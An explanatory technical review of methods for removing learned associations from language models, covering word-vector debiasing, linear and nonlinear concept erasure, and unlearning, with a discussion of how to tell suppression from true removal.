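# Removing learned associations from language models by subtraction, editing and unlearning

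## What an association is and what counts as removing it

An association is any regularity a language model learns from its training text that makes one word, fact or judgement more likely given another. It may be a fact, a stereotype, or the slant of newspapers that print only what a government permits. To remove an association from a trained model, researchers subtract a quantity that represents it, rewrite the weights that store it, or train the model further until the association no longer appears. A more ambitious use of subtraction would be to measure how a censored collection of text differs from an uncensored one, then subtract that difference from a much larger censored corpus, or from a model trained on it. How well any of this works depends on what "removing" means, since a model can stop showing an association and still contain it.

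### How "nurse" comes to predict "she"

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of "So long and thanks for", after which a model might put 44% on "all" and 33% on "the". To produce text, the program draws a word from this distribution, adds it to the end and starts again. (The units are really tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but in English most tokens match words.)

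The model calculates the probabilities using a long series of operations on its input and a fixed set of numbers called weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights. Training starts with random weights. A program feeds the model a passage, compares the model's prediction with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. Pretraining is the bulk of this process and covers trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning is further training of the same weights on a smaller, more selective set of text, such as examples of polite answers.

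A model learns prejudice through this same procedure as it learns facts. The adjustment that makes "Virginia Woolf" more likely after "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is" also makes "he" more likely after "The professor said that", if the training text keeps pairing "professor" with "he". In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) measured the link between "nurse" and "she" in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. After "The nurse said that", "she" had a probability of about 22.4% and "he" about 3.1%. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", "she" fell to 2.4% and "he" rose to 31.5%.

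Newer models still associate "nurse" with "she". *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" for sixty occupations in ten open models, and "she" was the most likely pronoun for "nurse" in nine of them. That count slightly overstates the association, because one of the nine, OLMo-2-7B, favours "she" for nearly every occupation, including engineer and surgeon. Its "she" for nurses mostly reflects this general preference. Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, favours "he" for every occupation except nurse. An association is always relative, so "she" has to be more likely after "nurse" than after other occupations.

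In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested whether the pairing of words in the training text causes a model to associate professions with genders. They used OLMo 2, a model whose makers publish the training data and many intermediate versions. In one stretch of that data they found the documents that mentioned stereotyped professions, swapped the gender of the pronouns, and repeated that stretch of training. They then measured how much better the model worked out whom a pronoun referred to when the pronoun fitted the stereotype than when it didn't. This gap shrank in both sizes of model and for both male and female stereotypes.

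In a parallel experiment on facts, they replaced every document in a stretch of data where the two halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", appeared together. Accuracy on those facts fell, but it stayed between 30.7 and 66.5 percentage points above the score for always guessing the most common answer. Learning stopped completely only when they replaced every document that mentioned either half. So text where two words appear together accounts for only part of an association, and the rest comes from elsewhere, perhaps from earlier data or chains of related documents. This is less surprising given the distributional hypothesis, an old idea in linguistics that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, and that a reader can learn a word's meaning from its contexts. A model could link "nurse" with "she" partly through the other words that surround both, so deleting every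 sentence that contains the pair would probably not remove the link.

### Where the link sits, and where one can reach it

A language model represents each word as a list of numbers called a word vector, and training gives similar vectors to words with similar uses. The model then passes the text through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector, called an activation, for every token. Vig and colleagues write h(l, i) for the activation of word i at layer l. The word vector for "nurse" is the same in every sentence, but its activation also reflects the words that came before it, so it can differ between "he became a nurse" and "she became a nurse". The model's weights stay fixed once training ends, while its activations are computed anew for each text.

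A concept such as gender often varies along a direction, a line in the space of word vectors or activations. To detect a concept, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes vectors as input and predicts, say, whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. Vig and colleagues point out that a probe can pick up information in the vectors that the model doesn't use. Trinley and colleagues therefore transplanted part of an activation from one sentence into another and checked whether the predicted pronoun changed. They found that transplanting a component tied to occupational stereotypes did change it. This component competes with two others, one for the pronoun already used for the person and one for the most recent pronoun.

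Anyone who wants to weaken the link can act on the training data, the weights, the representations (word vectors and activations) or the outputs. Swapping pronouns before training changes the data, while fine-tuning changes the weights. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes output methods that leave the weights alone and use a detector to intercept requests on unwanted topics. Filtering outputs or correcting activations while the model runs doesn't change the weights file, so anyone who has the file can run the model without either.

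### Suppression and removal

Suppression means that the model stops showing an association under ordinary questions, though its weights still carry it. An association is removed only when the weights no longer carry information about it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) includes a middle level, at which the knowledge is weaker but not gone. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) treats replacing one fact with another as a separate operation. Replacement supports a claim of removal only to the extent that someone has looked for traces of the old fact.

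*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, completed "I asked the nurse a question, and" with a mixture of "she" and "he". When the researchers turned up an internal feature related to awareness of gender bias to five times its normal maximum, the output instead stated that such sentences typically continue with "she" or "her" and that this reflects a stereotype. The association was therefore present even though the default completions used both pronouns. Removing it entirely may be undesirable, because a model with no trace of the stereotype could not explain it.

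A model's activations can keep information that no longer affects its outputs. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) explains this mathematically. The last step of a model multiplies the final activation R by a matrix W to get a score for each word, then converts the scores into probabilities. The conversion depends only on the differences between scores. If moving R along some direction v adds the same amount to every word's score, the probabilities do not change, so anything that varies only along v has no effect on the output.

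Let S be the sensitive content, Z the word that comes out, C the text so far, and ε a measure of how unevenly the word scores respond to a step along v. Let μ be the average position along v for each value of S. Under certain assumptions about the noise, they prove two bounds:

- what the output reveals: I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² · Var(μ)
- what the activation contains: I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. N(μ) measures how widely μ is spread, and τ² is the variance of the noise along v. The second bound does not depend on ε, so training can drive ε to zero, and the first quantity with it, without changing the second.

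The theorem proves this can happen, and the experiments suggest it does. One test question was in which year the television presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The answer in the training text was 2005. After unlearning (further training meant to make a model lose chosen knowledge), the model answered 2004, but a probe on a layer shortly before the last one still returned 2005. One correct year could be a lucky guess, but across the whole set of questions about news articles, probes on the last layers recovered more than the outputs revealed for all five existing methods tested.

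### A formal criterion: 1948 or 1949?

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal without reference to any particular question or probe. Its example is the founding year of the World Health Organization, which is 1948. In an imagined second world, the organization dates from 1949, the training text reflects that, and everything else is the same. Developers in both worlds train a model and then apply the same removal process. If the process worked, nobody who receives one of the two sets of weights should be able to tell which world it came from. The weights may differ because training involves chance, but no difference should depend on the year.

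In symbols, Y is the answer, θ the weights after training, and U the removal process. U removes the information if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

Suppose 1948 and 1949 are equally likely beforehand, so the year carries one bit of information. If the best possible analyst can always tell the year from the weights, the mutual information between the year and the weights is one bit. If the analyst is right three times in four, whichever year is true, the mutual information is about 0.19 bits. It is zero only when the analyst can do no better than guess at random.

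Under this definition, training a model not to give an answer does not necessarily remove the association, because the answer may still be recoverable. A model that always refuses the question may still contain the whole bit of information about which year is correct. So may a model that reliably gives the wrong year, since with only two candidates, its answer of "1949" reveals that the correct year is 1948.

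*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) adopts the criterion as the ideal for the field, but nobody can compute it for a real model, because that would take many training runs in both worlds and an analyst of unlimited skill. Deeb and Roger also restrict it to questions whose answers are practically impossible to guess from general knowledge. This includes whether a founding date is 1948 or 1949, but not the link between "nurse" and "she", which a model could reconstruct from employment statistics, novels, hospital memoirs and many other sources that no one proposes to delete. For stereotypes and political slant, the criterion is more of a guiding idea than a test.

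### The oracle model

In practice, removal is judged by comparing the edited model with one that never learned the association. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) defines this oracle model as one trained on the original pretraining data minus everything directly related to the unwanted capability. Because the oracle never learned the capability, it has no suppressed form of it. In the strictest version of the standard, which Xu and colleagues call exact unlearning, the edited weights must follow the same probability distribution as the weights of a model retrained without the unwanted data. Matching answers on a list of prompts is not enough, because Lee and colleagues showed that a model can match an oracle's outputs almost perfectly and still relearn the missing skill faster than the oracle does.

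The drawback is that training a large model twice is expensive. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, consider a true oracle out of reach for most researchers. As a substitute, they compare a model's activations for Harry Potter with its activations for fictitious authors, who were invented for a benchmark and so could not have appeared in the model's training data.

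A less obvious drawback is that someone must decide what text to train the oracle on. If they leave out only the sentences that pair "nurse" with "she", the experiments on co-occurrence suggest that some of the link would survive. If they leave out everything about nurses, the oracle would not be able to describe what a nurse does. They could also keep all the text but balance the pronouns. These oracles would behave differently, and no measurement can settle which is the right standard.

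### Tests short of an oracle

Most studies rely on tests that require fewer resources. Each can prove more easily that an association remains than that it is gone.

- Rephrased questions put the same request in other words or another format. A right answer shows that the earlier silence was suppression, while a wrong one covers only the phrasings that somebody tried. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) notes that some methods stop word-for-word recall but let the content out in paraphrase.
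- Indirect questions ask for something from which the target follows. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) is about this route: a model can rebuild a deleted fact, in several steps, from related facts left in place. Success shows that the answer is within reach, but not whether the weights still store it or the model inferred it.
- Probes show what the activations contain, whatever the outputs look like. They do not show that the model uses it, and a negative result is only as good as the probe. RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles activations on unwanted topics, does well against simple linear probes, yet Reisizadeh and colleagues recovered hazardous biology from it with a probe that generates whole answers. Deeb and Roger add that probes can miss information that sits in the weights without surfacing in the activations.
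- Retraining tests train the model on some of the forgotten items and then ask about the others. If the items are independent of one another, any that return must have been in the weights all along. If none return, removal is likelier but not certain, since a method could hide each fact in a different part of the model. Deeb and Roger also warn that independent items are hard to construct when the target is a general skill, and much the same must hold for a stereotype.

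### When suppression is enough

Often it is enough to change a model's behavior without removing the underlying association. A company whose chatbot is too curt, or uses too many exclamation marks, wants different answers in ordinary use, so ordinary questions are the right test. If the curt style survives in the weights and a determined user can coax it out, no one is harmed.

By contrast, private data in a model whose weights anyone can download has to be removed, not just suppressed. A home address that the model declines to give is still in the weights. Someone who wants it can switch off any filter, rephrase the request thousands of times, attach probes or retrain the model, and needs to succeed only once. The developer cannot recall the downloaded copies. The European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, is another reason to require removal, because it gives people a right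 to erasure. Even removal from the weights may not be enough, as Xu and colleagues point out, because an address deleted from a record can remain in a summary or a cached reply.

When a developer runs a model on its own servers, it is less clear whether dangerous knowledge must be removed or only suppressed. Outsiders can only send the model questions, so very strong suppression would in principle be enough, and Deeb and Roger concede that removal is more than safety strictly requires. They still prefer removal because resistance to clever questioning is hard to measure and developers have tended to overestimate it.

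## Subtracting a gender direction from word vectors

In 2016, most language software used ready-made tables of word vectors, such as Google's word2vec or Stanford's GloVe. Researchers call these vectors static because each word has the same vector in every sentence. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) tried to remove gender stereotypes by subtraction from a word2vec table built from Google News articles. The table had 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases. Researchers could use it to solve puzzles such as "man is to king as woman is to what?", but it also gave "homemaker" as the completion of "man is to computer programmer as woman is to".

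### Finding the direction

A program solves these puzzles by arithmetic. The difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between "king" and "queen", so such differences seem to point along a gender direction. Any one pair is an unreliable guide because its words may have other meanings. "Man" is also an exclamation and a verb, and "grandfather" can mean to exempt something from a new rule. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took the differences for ten pairs, including she–he, woman–man, mother–father and Mary–John, and ran principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. The first component accounted for far more of the variation than any other. They scaled it to length 1 and called it g.

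To measure a word's bias, they projected its vector w onto g. The projection, w·g, is what you get by multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results. Every vector in the table has length 1, so the projection lies between −1 and 1. If g points towards the female words, a positive projection means that a word leans female. (On a simpler direction that used only "she" and "he", the most female occupations were "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist", and the most male were "maestro", "skipper" and "protege".) For a set N of words that ought to be neutral, the direct bias is the average size of the projection:

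direct bias = (1/|N|) Σ |w·g|

For 327 occupations it came to 0.08.

### Taking it out

The subtraction replaces w with

w′ = w − (w·g)g.

The new vector w′ has no component along g, because w′·g = w·g − (w·g)(g·g) and g·g = 1. The program then stretches w′ back to length 1. This should remove gender from "nurse" but not from "queen", so someone has to decide which words are gendered by definition. Bolukbasi and colleagues used a dictionary to list 218 such words, then trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 words from the full vocabulary. They treated every other word as neutral.

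Gendered pairs need a further step. "Babysit" was much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", and part of that gap lies outside g. Equalising takes the parts of the two vectors that lie outside g, averages them into a vector ν, and puts the pair at equal distances on either side of it:

grandmother = ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

grandfather = ν − √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

The vector w′ of a neutral word is now at right angles to the gender direction g, so its similarity to each of "grandmother" and "grandfather" is w′·ν, and "babysit" is equally close to both. The drawback is that "grandfather" loses its legal sense along with its stereotypes.

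US crowd workers judged the 150 best she–he analogies produced by the word vectors before and after the subtraction. A majority of workers saw a stereotype in 19% of the analogies before it and 6% after. The vectors now completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "physician" instead of "nurse", and scores on standard tests of word similarity hardly changed. Bolukbasi and colleagues also described what they called indirect bias, where two neutral words are close because of gender. "Receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of its similarity to "softball" to gender. After the subtraction, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations nearest the softball end of the softball–football axis, although "bookkeeper" still was.

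*Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) confines gender to one coordinate during training instead of subtracting it afterwards. It adds two penalties to ordinary GloVe training, which adjusts the vectors until their products match how often words occur together. The first penalty pushes words that are male by definition and words that are female by definition apart in the last coordinate. The second applies to neutral words and equals (v·a)², where a is the word's vector without its last coordinate and v is the average difference between male and female words in those same coordinates. Users can drop the last coordinate to get neutral vectors, or keep it if they need the gender information, as a medical researcher might. The average projection of occupations on the she–he direction was 0.080 in ordinary GloVe, 0.052 in the new vectors, called GN-GloVe,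 and 0.019 with Bolukbasi's subtraction.

### Nurse, receptionist and engineer

An invented table with three coordinates shows how a stereotype could survive the subtraction. The first coordinate is gender, so the gender direction is g = (1, 0, 0). The second is high for words that tend to appear near "caring" and "friendly" and low for words that tend to appear near "machine". The third reflects how much training a job takes.

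| Word | Before | After subtracting g |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.5, 0.6, 0.6) | (0, 0.6, 0.6) |
| receptionist | (0.6, 0.7, −0.3) | (0, 0.7, −0.3) |
| engineer | (−0.5, −0.6, 0.6) | (0, −0.6, 0.6) |

All three words now have a projection of zero, so the bias is gone by the definition above. But the second coordinate, which was correlated with the first, is unchanged. A rule that classifies a word as female if its second coordinate is positive still sorts all three words correctly. Nurse is also still more similar to receptionist (a product of 0.24) than to engineer (a product of 0), leaving out the rescaling to keep the arithmetic simple.

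Zeroing the second coordinate as well would turn both "nurse" and "engineer" into (0, 0, 0.6), erasing the difference between the two jobs. That coordinate encodes both the stereotype and part of the words' meaning.

The subtraction changes most similarities even less in a real table than in this one. For any two words, w·v = (w·g)(v·g) + w′·v′, so before rescaling the similarity falls by the product of the two projections. If both projections have the average size for occupations, 0.08, the similarity changes by 0.0064.

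### What remained

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested how much gender information was left in both sets of debiased vectors. They removed the words that are gendered by definition and labelled the others male or female by their projection on the he–she direction in the biased vectors. Then they tested whether they could recover those labels from the debiased vectors.

One test used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to split the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two clusters without the gender labels. A second test trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and used it to predict the gender of the other 4,000. Guessing would score 50% on either test. A third test counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours were male-biased and correlated that count with the word's original bias.

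| Test | Bolukbasi's subtraction: before → after | Zhao's separate coordinate: ordinary GloVe → GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Classifier predicts gender | 98.25% → 88.88% | 98.65% → 96.53% |
| Correlation with neighbours | 0.741 → 0.686 | 0.773 → 0.736 |
| Same, professions only | 0.747 → 0.606 | 0.820 → 0.792 |

After the subtraction, "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". These tests used the most strongly gendered words, so the percentages would probably be lower for mildly gendered ones. Still, the 5,000 words in the classifier test are nearly a fifth of the 26,189 that Gonen and Goldberg kept from Bolukbasi's table. The labels came from the projection before the subtraction, so the classifier was recovering the quantity that the subtraction had set to zero.

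They also ran three association tests, which measure whether female names are closer than male names to one group of words than to another. To get a p-value, the test shuffles the words between groups and counts how often chance produces an association at least as strong. For family against career words, the p-value was too small to register in Bolukbasi's vectors and 0.000077 in Zhao's. For arts against mathematics, the values were 0.00016 and 0.00031, and for arts against science, 0.0467 and 0.0064. These tests are the weakest part of the evidence because a p-value doesn't show how strong an association is. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) also proved that the test can find bias in neutral words when the words that define the two groups differ in frequency.

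Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction can measure a word's gender association but "does not determine" it. Setting a word's projection onto that direction to zero therefore removes the measured association but leaves most of the underlying association in place. The same would apply to a political slant measured along a direction in word vectors from censored text.

### Why one direction was not enough

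Ethayarajh and colleagues worked out what the subtraction does achieve. GloVe and word2vec in effect compress a large table M, which records how strongly each word is associated with each other word in the training text. Call a word w unbiased with respect to the pair "he" and "she" if its entries for the two, M(w, he) and M(w, she), are equal. Suppose the vectors reproduce M perfectly. Then, under a further assumption about how the vectors relate to M, subtracting the differences between the pairs gives the same result as training on a text in which every other word is unbiased with respect to those pairs. (Strictly, one has to subtract every direction that the differences span, not only the main component, and leave the vectors at their original lengths.)

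This lets subtraction imitate an oracle model with little computation, but the guarantee covers only the word pairs used to compute the direction. For example, subtracting the difference between "man" and "woman" guarantees nothing about "policeman" and "policewoman". Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may be why Gonen and Goldberg could still cluster words by gender. In the imagined text, "nurse" appears equally often with "he" and "she" but still appears with "receptionist".

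*It's All in the Name* (2019) found that adding copies of the training sentences with the gendered words swapped did not remove indirect bias either.

Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, found that subtracting more directions doesn't solve the problem. They tested word2vec, GloVe and FastText, another kind of static vector. The first component held about 48% of the variation among the gendered pairs, and removing it brought the direct bias close to zero in all three sets of vectors. As they removed more components, scores on an association test fell slowly and unevenly, sometimes rising again, while the vectors moved steadily further from their original positions. Words also tended to lose more of their old neighbours, as "nurse" and "engineer" did in the invented table.

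### Does the leftover information change any decision?

One good reply to Gonen and Goldberg is that their tests, like any probe, can pick up information that a program built on the vectors doesn't use. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) gave a clear example in *Amnesic Probing*, using BERT, an early Google language model. A probe could tell from BERT's activations whether a word began a phrase, with 85% accuracy. Yet when they erased that information, BERT still predicted words with about 94% accuracy, as well as before. Erasing detailed parts of speech cut that accuracy to 12%, while erasing the same number of random directions cut it only to 56%. So BERT was using the parts of speech at that point, but apparently not the phrase boundaries.

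Gonen and Goldberg worried that a résumé-screening program that never sees an applicant's gender could still learn to favour men from words associated with men. Their tests show that enough gender information remains after the subtraction to make this possible. Testing whether it happens would require erasing the remaining information, retraining the program and checking whether its decisions change. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out the full set of checks for such a test. The information must be present, and removing it must change performance more than removing the same amount of random information does. Putting it back should roughly restore the original performance.

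The closest thing to such a test comes from coreference resolution, which means working out which person a pronoun refers to. Zhao and colleagues used sentences such as "The CEO raised the salary of the receptionist because he is generous", along with versions that swap the pronoun. With ordinary GloVe vectors, the program scored 30.2 points higher when the right answer fitted the stereotype. Bolukbasi's subtraction cut that gap to 15.7 points, and GN-GloVe without its gender coordinate cut it to 16.1. Both methods changed the program's decisions, even though gender was still easy to recover from the vectors. But these sentences contain "he" or "she", and both methods specifically target the link between occupations and such words.

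*Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (Dawkins, 2021) therefore uses sentences with no gendered words, such as "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful". A program that links "beautiful" with "nurse" through gender should do better on this sentence than on the one with the two jobs swapped. With a newer coreference program, Bolukbasi's method lowered the gap on the older sentences from 29.0 points to 7.4, and Zhao's lowered it to 2.3. On the new sentences, Bolukbasi's method lowered the gap from 17.4 points to 14.3, while Zhao's raised it to 18.3.

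Two of Dawkins's other results complicate this apparently strong support for Gonen and Goldberg. Removing one direction after another, until a linear classifier could barely beat chance at identifying gender, widened the gap to 22.4 points. When Dawkins also trained the coreference program on text with the genders swapped, the gap with Zhao's vectors fell from 18.3 points to 2.4. The vectors themselves were unchanged, and a linear classifier could identify gender from them with 99.1% accuracy. With Bolukbasi's vectors, the same swap widened the gap to 27.0 points. Evidently, how much gender information can be recovered from the vectors is a poor guide to how much a program will use. The program also used a second set of vectors, which vary with context and which Dawkins did not alter, so some of the remaining bias may have come from those.

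Subtraction can also widen the gap in how accurately a program classifies women and men. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, trained a program to identify people's occupations from about 400,000 online biographies. They measured the difference between women and men in the share of correct answers, averaged over 28 occupations. Bolukbasi's original method raised this gap from 0.091 to 0.119. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and their small, erratic gender components had obscured the clear signal from "she" and "he". Removing those components made the signal easier to detect. When Prost and colleagues subtracted g from every word, including "she" and "he", and merged the gendered pairs, the gap fell to 0.069 with almost no loss of accuracy. A classifier's success at predicting gender from the program's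 last internal layer was 86% before any subtraction, 88% with the original method and 66% with the stronger one.

*On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* (Dev, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared subtracting the she–he direction from every word with subtracting a random direction. A program had to classify whether "The accountant ate a bagel" implies "The man ate a bagel", contradicts it, or does neither. The correct answer is neither, but with ordinary GloVe vectors the program chose it for only 39.4% of such pairs. That rose to 51.9% after the she–he direction was subtracted, but only to 40.5% after a random direction was subtracted, so the program was using the gender direction itself. The experiment did not show whether the remaining errors came from leftover gender information or were ordinary mistakes, and neither Dawkins nor Prost and colleagues ran the full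 set of checks on the leftover information.

Judging a set of vectors directly would take much less work than building a program on top of it. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) trained hundreds of programs on vectors with more or less bias and found no reliable relation between the association test and the programs' behaviour. In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) pointed out that the two measurements had often covered different stereotypes, such as school subjects in one and occupations in the other. When they used the same words for both, the correlation rose to between 0.83 and 0.91 for coreference but stayed weak for detecting hate speech. Even vectors that scored zero on the association test left a coreference gap of about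 10 points. They add that their results do not carry over directly to large language models, for which researchers have since developed other methods of erasure.

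## Erasing a concept from a language model's activations

Concept erasure changes word vectors or activations so that a probe of a stated kind can no longer detect a concept in them. It finds the direction to remove from labelled examples, whereas Bolukbasi's subtraction used a list of gendered word pairs, so its direction depended on which pairs were chosen. To erase gender from a model's activations for biographies, for example, a researcher collects the activations for thousands of biographies, labels each one "woman" or "man", and calculates an edit that stops such a probe from predicting the labels. The researcher can then apply the same edit to the activations for any new biography.

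Much of the theory concerns linear probes, which multiply each number in a vector by a fixed weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can also respond to combinations of numbers.

### From one direction to every linear trace

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) use a linear probe to find the direction to remove. They train the probe to predict gender, which gives a vector of weights w, and then subtract each vector's component along w. That probe can no longer predict gender, because its score w·x is zero for every edited vector x. A new probe trained on the edited vectors can usually still predict gender using another direction, so they remove that direction too, and repeat until no new linear probe beats guessing. The method is called iterative null-space projection because each round projects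 the vectors onto the null space of that round's w, which is the set of vectors with a score of zero.

They tried this on GloVe vectors for 7,500 male-biased words, 7,500 female-biased words and 7,500 neutral ones. Before the edit, a linear probe distinguished the male-biased words from the female-biased ones with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of editing, accuracy fell to 49.3%, about chance. But a small neural network still recovered gender from the same vectors with 85.0% accuracy, so the method answered Gonen and Goldberg's objection only for linear probes.

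Removing 35 directions also damages whatever else those directions encode. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that removing a single direction protects about as well against linear probes and lets words keep more of their old neighbours. That direction is δ, the difference between the average vectors of the two groups. Subtracting the component along a unit vector w turns δ into δ − (δ·w)w, which is zero only when w is parallel to δ. A probe's weight vector usually isn't, because it also depends on how the numbers in the vectors vary together. Each round of null-space projection therefore tends to leave part of the difference that the next probe can detect.

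In the invented table of nurse, receptionist and engineer, δ is (1.05, 1.25, −0.45), so zeroing only the first coordinate left most of δ in place.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly what an edit must do to defeat linear probes. Let X be the activation and let Z be 1 for women and 0 for men. The condition is that every coordinate of X has zero covariance with Z:

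Cov(Xᵢ, Z) = P(Z = 1) · (E[Xᵢ | Z = 1] − E[Xᵢ]) = 0.

Here P is a probability and E is an average. The covariance is zero exactly when the average for women equals the average for everyone, which means it also equals the average for men.

Making the average vectors for women and men equal is enough to stop a linear probe from beating guessing. A linear probe's average score for each group is its score for that group's average vector, so equal average vectors give equal average scores, whatever weights the probe uses. Training normally minimises a convex penalty, one whose graph curves upwards, as in logistic regression. With such a penalty, giving the members of a group different scores leads to an average penalty at least as high as giving them all the group's average score. Since that average is the same for both groups, the probe can't do better than to give every biography the same score.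 Belrose and colleagues also proved the converse, that if the average vectors differ, some linear probe trained in the ordinary way will beat guessing.

Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by the average squared distance they move, among all edits that multiply by a matrix and add a constant. For a concept with two values, the formula reduces to

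r(x) = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ,

where μ is the average of all the vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. Every vector moves along δ, and Σ determines how far. The difference between the groups' averages becomes δ − δ, or zero. This holds exactly for the examples used to calculate the edit and only approximately for new ones.

### Four biographies that defeat a linear probe

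Equal averages do not mean that the groups look alike. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, one for the job and one for the writing style of the biography, and that there are equal numbers of each of these four kinds:

| Biography | Job | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1 | 1 |
| Male nurse | 1 | −1 |
| Female engineer | −1 | −1 |
| Male engineer | −1 | 1 |

The average is (0, 0) for women and (0, 0) for men. The covariance with gender is already zero, so LEACE would leave these vectors exactly as they are, and a linear probe trained on them would learn nothing. Yet job multiplied by style is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, so a nonlinear probe that computes this product is right every time. (Logicians call this pattern XOR, or "exclusive or".)

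LEACE defeats every linear probe as measured by the average penalty that probes are trained to minimise, but the theorem doesn't cover the accuracy of every possible line. On this table, a line that separates the female nurses from everyone else would classify three of the four kinds correctly. Ordinary training doesn't pick that line, because its average penalty is no lower than that of a constant score.

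The table also shows how gender can reappear in a subgroup. Among nurses alone, a linear probe can predict gender from style. Ravfogel and colleagues had warned that a probe trained only on nurses could still beat guessing even when the dataset as a whole passed the test. To address this, they trained each round's probe on people from a single, randomly chosen profession.

### The price of defeating nonlinear probes

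To stop nonlinear probes from detecting gender as well, an edit has to make the whole distribution of activations the same for women and men. Three recent methods attempt this. Their developers tested them all on a large collection of online biographies labelled with 28 professions, aiming to erase gender from BERT's activations while keeping the profession readable.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) presents LEOPARD, which is still a projection but removes hundreds of directions. It first applies a version of LEACE, then searches for a smaller set of dimensions in which the two groups' distributions match. The user chooses how many of BERT's 768 dimensions to keep.

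*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) describes a method, Obliviator, that trains a series of small networks to transform the activations step by step. Each step lowers a measure of the statistical dependence between the activations and gender, which reaches zero only when the two are independent. Each step is also meant to preserve dependence on the original activations and, if the user supplies profession labels, on profession. In tests on biographies and tweets, nonlinear probes scored 8 to 14 percentage points above chance after the best earlier methods and close to chance after Obliviator.

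*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, October 2026) proposed an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a vector and then rebuild it. The first network turns the activation x into an erased version z. The second tries to rebuild x from z and the gender label. Training penalises both poor rebuilding and any dependence between z and gender. Because the second network receives the gender label separately, z can omit gender but must keep everything else needed to rebuild x.

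| Method | Gender recovered | Profession recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% |
| Always guessing the most common answer | 53.5% | 33.5% |

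The Obliviator and autoencoder rows come from Simai and colleagues, who compared their own method, the autoencoder, with a rival's. The autoencoder also had an advantage on newer models, though it erased gender less completely from the activations of one of them, Llama 3.2 1B. On that model, it kept profession accuracy at about 81%, but probes still recovered gender about 63% of the time.

Simai and colleagues prove that their method erases gender completely and loses nothing else, but only if rebuilding is perfect, z is exactly independent of gender, and everything else in the activation was already independent of gender. They acknowledge that the last assumption is an idealisation. In real biographies, the information to be preserved includes the person's profession, and some professions have a higher share of women than others.

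Akbari and colleagues found that erasing a concept did less damage to other information in more capable models. Using activations from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model and profession labels, they erased gender with only a small loss of accuracy in predicting profession. They suggest that the damage reflects how a particular model's representations of two concepts overlap, and not necessarily a link between the concepts in the world.

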